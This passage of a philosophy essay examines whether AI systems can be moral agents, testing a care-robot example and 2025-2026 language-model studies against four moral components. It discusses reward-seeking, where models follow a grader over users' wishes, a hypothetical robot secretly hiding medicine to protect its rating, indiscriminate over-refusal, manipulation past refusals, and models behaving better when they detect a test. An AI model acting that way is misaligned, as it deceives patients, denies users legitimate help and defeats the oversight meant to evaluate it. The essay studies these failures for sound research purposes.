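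Formosa and Ryan discussed their joint work in *Video Game Design Lessons from Moral Psychology*, a 2023 episode of the Ethics and Video Games Podcast. The episode notes describe research on how players make and experience ethical decisions. They list artificial intelligence among the subjects each man has worked on, but they do not mention AMAs or apply moral psychology to machines. The only documented link is therefore the single citation about human practice, and using the four components to assess a machine goes beyond the 2021 paper.

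### The neo-Aristotelian objection

Formosa and Ryan define an artificial moral agent by what it does. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle object that machines only produce results, so nothing a machine does is a moral action. They distinguish production, which aims at a result outside the activity, from action in the full sense, whose point lies in the activity itself. A chair is good if it is sturdy and comfortable, whether a person or a machine made it. But a gift of money is generous only if the giver means to help, rather than to get publicity.

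The argument rests on Aristotle's account of voluntary action, in which an act begins in the agent, who knows what he or she is doing and why. A machine gets its goals from its designers and can choose only how to pursue them. Neo-Aristotelians also hold that reason and free will belong to a living human being who seeks a good life as a whole, so they reject the idea that a machine could be a moral agent in just one domain.

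The pedestrian-counting car still meets Formosa and Ryan's definition, because it takes in information, applies an ethical rule and acts without human input, and the definition requires no inner purpose. The objection is that a machine could meet the definition without being a moral agent. Formosa and Ryan can accept much of this, since they already reserve consciousness and free will for Level 4.

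Formosa and Ryan have more difficulty with a phrase they borrow from Moor, who describes explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A person who acts from honesty cares about honesty, whereas the car uses the principle of happiness as one step in a calculation. Formosa and Ryan could use the phrase in this weaker sense, but then it would describe how the machine reaches its output without giving the machine moral credit.

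Moor replies to a similar worry with the example of a chess program, which plays well without being conscious. The comparison works if acting morally, like playing chess, is a matter of making the right moves. Neo-Aristotelians deny this because they think the agent's reasons are part of what makes an action good. Both sides could be right about different aspects of a triage robot. Patients have an interest in whether it allocates medicine fairly, whatever goes on inside it, but a fair allocation would not make the robot a fair-minded agent or responsible for its mistakes.

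### Agency without consciousness

Formosa later took a stricter view of agency in a paper written without Ryan. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency. Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings in order to survive. They argue that AI systems only appear to pursue goals, because they operate within objectives people programmed into them. These systems also lack full autonomy, which requires an agent to reflect on its values and make them its own.

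Both papers use three criteria from Floridi and Sanders but interpret adaptability differently. In the 2021 paper it means acting on ethical judgements in new situations, whereas in the 2025 paper it means changing one's behaviour through experience. The pedestrian-counting car could therefore be a Level 3a agent by the 2021 standard but not an agent by the 2025 one.

Part of the case against current systems is out of date. Formosa and colleagues describe large language models as purely reactive, dependent on fixed training data and unable to adapt to new contexts. That description fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but by 2026 developers were also using these models as agents that carry out long tasks, check the results of each step and change their plans. Such a system adapts during a task, even if the underlying model stays the same.

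The published version, a 2026 book chapter titled *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, still denies that current systems have genuine agency. Better performance alone would not refute this, because the main argument is about where a system's goals come from. An agent that revises its plan may still be pursuing an objective that someone else gave it. But evolution gave the bacterium its goals, so an outside origin cannot be enough to disqualify a machine. The important difference seems to be that the bacterium acts to keep itself going.

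Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might have limited moral agency without consciousness. It would have to identify the moral considerations in complex situations, weigh competing principles and reach ethical decisions across a wide range of new cases. These requirements are closer to Level 3b than to Level 3a, so the pedestrian-counting car would not qualify. They think a hybrid design is the most promising way to build such a system.

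A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral duties. A bear is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because it is wrong to torture a bear but nobody blames one for stealing food. Philosophers usually assume that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues are interested in machines without consciousness because they suggest that such a machine might be an exception. It could make moral decisions, but nothing could matter to it, so people would owe it nothing for its own sake.

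Formosa and colleagues present this as an idea to explore, and say they are not arguing against the view that moral agency requires consciousness. They also hesitate over whether the future machine would really deliberate or only appear to. The difference matters because they dismiss the agency of current systems as an appearance produced by design and training. A hybrid system would also get its principles from designers and training, and they do not explain why its deliberation would be any more genuine.

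## Testing artificial agents against the four components

The test below combines the four components from the games research with a case from the 2021 paper, in which a care robot's patient refuses her medicine. The test is a reconstruction, and Formosa and Ryan do not state it themselves.

Formosa and Ryan think a robot built only for safety would handle this case badly. They prefer a machine like EthEl, a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that weighs the harm of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy.

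### The care robot

Suppose the robot brings an elderly woman her evening tablets and she refuses them. The robot first has to notice that her refusal raises a moral question. The tablets may be making her sick, she may want a clear head for her daughter's visit, or she may be too confused to know what they are. She may not say which, and the only clue may be an untouched dinner. A robot without moral sensitivity would just record the missed dose and offer the tablets again in ten minutes.

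Next, the robot has to weigh what it has noticed. Missing one cholesterol tablet does little harm, but missing a seizure drug could be dangerous. Her refusal also carries less weight if she cannot understand what she is refusing. A robot with poor moral judgement might notice her confusion and still treat her "no" as final, or it might treat every refusal as a sign of confusion.

Moral focus matters if the robot has other aims. Suppose the care company rates it on the number of doses taken. A robot that lacks moral focus works out that the woman is entitled to refuse, but still crushes the tablet into her yoghurt to protect its rating.

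Finally, the robot has to carry out its decision. If it decides to tell a nurse and the nurse does not answer, leaving one message and closing the task would be a failure of moral action. The robot needs to try another number, ask the woman what is wrong in a way she will respond to, and check on her during the night.

A much simpler machine could count as an explicit ethical agent. For example, a doctor could enter a number for the harm of missing each drug, and the designers could enter a number for the importance of respecting a refusal. When the patient pressed a button marked "no", the robot would compare the numbers and either leave her alone or alert a nurse. It would represent two ethical considerations, apply them to any drug on the list and act on the result.

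But the doctor and the designers have done all the noticing and most of the weighing. The robot has no competing aim to test its focus, and its only action is to send a message. It would treat the woman who feels sick and the woman who is confused the same way. Formosa and Ryan could reply that this robot copes badly with novel situations, but it does no worse than the pedestrian-counting car, which they accept as a Level 3a agent.

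### Moral sensitivity in language models

Language models are a harder case, because nobody enters the moral considerations for them one by one. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers evaluating the moral competence of language models. In almost all of them, whoever prepared the cases had still picked out the facts that mattered beforehand. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information.

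Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested six models with and without this help. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public answered questions about twelve cases from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs.

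The second experiment used twelve new cases and 586 assessors. The researchers removed morally loaded words, hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, and added answers from professional philosophers. The table gives the scores for identifying relevant features, with the public's answers set at zero.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
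| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The scores are log-odds, so a model's answer should win about 58 per cent of its comparisons with a human answer at +0.33 and about 41 per cent at −0.35. Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new cases, but no model did worse at giving reasons or reaching clear conclusions.

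The comparison disadvantaged the models in one respect, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case. Unlike the old cases, the new ones contained buried facts and could not have appeared in the models' training data, so some of the drop in performance may come from lost familiarity. The philosophers scored no better than the public, which raises some doubt about whether the assessors were measuring moral skill.

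A later study by some of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), was more favourable. The team asked eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then repeated each case with distractions, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A model that recognises what matters should give much the same list both times.

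The lists often varied in length but stayed similar in meaning. The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller model scored about that low in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. But the researchers acknowledge that a model could score well by giving the same vague list every time. The study also did not compare models with people.

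In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar concludes that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved". Lazar co-authored both studies, so the essay is not an independent check on them. He also writes that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features. The 2025 results do not support the claim about philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment. In that experiment, no model scored significantly above the public on this question.

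Both studies also prompted the models to identify morally relevant features, which indicated that there were some to find. The care robot gets no such prompt, so these tests cannot show whether a model would avoid ethical fading while performing another task.

The robot would also have to work from sight and sound. Lazar accepts that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already done most of what moral sensitivity requires. His group has labelled 190 first-person video clips to test models on less filtered material, but he says they cannot yet make definitive claims about this work.

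### Moral judgement in language models

The evidence on judgement depends heavily on what researchers ask a model to produce. MoReBench pairs moral dilemmas with lists of points that philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that three leading models scored only 68 to 72 per cent when they wrote open-ended analyses. When the models instead listed what a good analysis should cover, they captured 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points.

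Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original test understated the models' ability. They found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised model scores by 18.4 points on average. However, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 per cent of the points in its lists but scored only 54 per cent for its analyses, so listing considerations seems to be easier than analysing them. The care robot has to turn its list into a decision about a particular patient and drug, and the higher scores are little evidence of whether it can.

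Decisions can also change for bad reasons. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short emotional stories before unrelated moral choices. A story about a foul smell, for example, should not affect whether someone helps the victim of a hit-and-run. In cases with a clear right answer, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B over 30 per cent less likely on average to follow the moral rule. The choices of GPT-4.1, the largest model tested, changed much less, and several of the changes were not statistically significant.

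The 2026 sensitivity study used the same stories and found that the models' lists of relevant features stayed consistent. A model might therefore keep noticing the right facts while its verdict changes, which would be a failure of judgement rather than sensitivity. The two studies tested different models, so they do not establish this.

Some changes of context ought to affect a moral judgment. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered dilemmas about breaking a moral rule by spelling out the benefits of breaking it, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

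In a survey of 132 people, judgments shifted in the same direction as the models' did. People shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them (12 points) and least when it spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas the models on average responded most to the benefits. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answer when they changed theirs. Favouring one's family may be a bias, so the human pattern is not a standard of correctness. But a care robot tested only on standard cases could still surprise its users when the details change.

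### Moral focus and the pull of reward

*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing an agent's moral motivation by making a good act more burdensome. A charity volunteer who wants to impress a date will stop when the date leaves, while one who cares about the charity will put up with more hardship.

The researchers trained pairs of simulated agents to gather fruit. The short agent could digest only yellow fruit and needed the tall agent to pick it from the trees. The tall agent could reach and eat everything, so it gained no fruit by helping. A desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, and the wider the desert, the more the tall agent gave up by helping.

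The tall agent's reward included a penalty for getting ahead of its partner:

reward = own fruit − β × (own recent reward − partner's recent reward)

The penalty applied only when the tall agent was ahead. As the desert widened, the agent consistently gave more help with β at 0.75 than at 0.5. With β at 0.25, it gave no help once the desert widened.

The researchers built these different levels of concern into the agents, so the result mainly shows that the test can detect them. An agent might also keep helping because it is inflexible about everything. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to increase what the agent gave up to do a morally neutral task as well. Without that comparison, they drew no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition.

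For language models, a more realistic rival to moral concern is the pursuit of a high score. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores their output and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model may therefore learn to pursue the score, like the players of *The Great Fire* who chased points. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

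This failure is the same as, or close to, that of the robot that hides the tablet in the yoghurt. The experiment shows that reward training can make models pursue the score more strongly, but not how strongly models that have had safety training pursue it. What users or developers want is also only a stand-in for what morality requires. A direct test of moral focus would put the grader's wishes in conflict with something the model itself had judged to be right.

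### Moral action in language models

There is little evidence about action. Of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, 66 used fixed cases and only two used interactive ones, both based on text games. A fixed case ends when the model answers, so it cannot show whether the model would keep trying if the nurse didn't pick up the phone.

Snoswell and colleagues argue that models are far better at understanding morality than at behaving morally, and that how well they understand it does not predict how they behave. They cite a 2024 study that found people could easily manipulate models trained to refuse harmful requests once the models were operating a web browser. Shaw and colleagues mention two studies from 2025 that report a gap between the values models state and the values their actions express.

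Lazar also describes an experiment on what models do when users ask for help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd or illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Grok helped even with many harmful requests. Claude and Gemini were better at telling these cases apart. Lazar attributes the indiscriminate refusals to training, not to a lack of ability. If that is right, a model could understand that a care home's rule is absurd and still enforce it against a patient.

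These findings suggest that good answers are weak evidence of good conduct. But a single refusal or choice does not test the persistence and practical skill that moral action also requires. To test those, researchers would need to ask a model what it ought to do, give it the same problem as part of a long task, and put obstacles in its way.

### Whether a human model suits machines

One objection to testing artificial agents this way is that the four components describe people, whose moral abilities depend partly on feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about moral competence in general, arguing that current language models lack it if it requires motivation and concern for others.

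In *Crocodile Tears* (2025), a Harvard working paper, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu respond by choosing components that do not require emotion. Expertise is knowing about moral issues and arguing credibly for a solution, which is close to moral judgement. Sensitivity becomes detecting a moral issue without feeling anything about it. Coherence means that choices match stated beliefs, and transparency means being open about the values behind them.

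The researchers tested sensitivity by running GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15 times each. In every run, the model faced three business or policy choices, rated their difficulty and picked an option. The choices differed in whether they involved "sacred" values, such as human safety, that people resist trading for money.

| Choice | Average difficulty | Chose first option | No preference | Chose second option |
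|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragic (two sacred values) | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Taboo (sacred against ordinary) | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine (two ordinary values) | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

People find tragic choices the hardest and split roughly evenly between the options. The models rated them as hard but nearly always chose the same option, for example putting worker safety above reducing pollution. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, since the models seem to struggle with a decision that they make almost uniformly.

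That reading is too harsh. Running one model fifteen times is more like asking one person fifteen times than asking fifteen people, and a person can find a choice hard but still make it the same way each time. The models also favoured the first option in the routine choices, by 26 to 3, so the order of the options may explain part of the pattern.

The Harvard framework is easier to apply to machines, but it is incomplete. A care robot could know medical ethics, detect a patient's distress, announce that it puts completed doses first, and act accordingly. It would have expertise, sensitivity, transparency and coherence, but it would still override the patient. The robot's fault is that it lacks moral focus. This diagnosis does not assume that the robot has feelings, because moral focus concerns which aim takes priority when two conflict.

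Matthew Brophy's ten functional criteria for artificial moral agents (2025) are further removed from human psychology. One of them is corrigibility, or openness to correction by people, which has no counterpart among Rest's components. A nurse would want to be able to correct a care robot no matter how good its judgement was.

Testing machines against a human model also involves assumptions about which abilities go together. The evidence that the components are distinct comes from people, such as the dental students. Kilov and colleagues say they did not design their experiments to test whether an AI model's moral skills vary together, so a machine's weaknesses may not correspond to the four components.

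### Whether behaviour reveals motivation

The other main objection is that researchers see only what a machine does, and the same behaviour can have different causes. A robot might hide a dementia patient's tablet in yoghurt to protect its rating, or because it has judged, rightly or wrongly, that the deception is best for her. Formosa and Ryan mention that designers might build robots to deceive for moral reasons of this kind.

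People's motives are hidden too, and observers infer them by seeing what changes a person's behaviour. Mao's group did this by changing how much an agent lost by helping, and Højmark's by changing what the model believed its grader wanted. The second method suits the care robot better. The same act usually serves both the patient's interests and the robot's rating, so researchers learn most by separating the two. If the robot hides tablets only when the company counts doses, it is probably doing so for the sake of its rating.

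Such a test can still mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. Lazar says this is an obstacle to extending his work on unjust rules. However, researchers can look inside a model in a way they cannot with a person. Sauter and Schirmer found a pattern in models' internal activity that they could adjust to make the models' judgements more or less sensitive to context. They used it to control the models' choices, but did not test whether it could reveal a model's aims.
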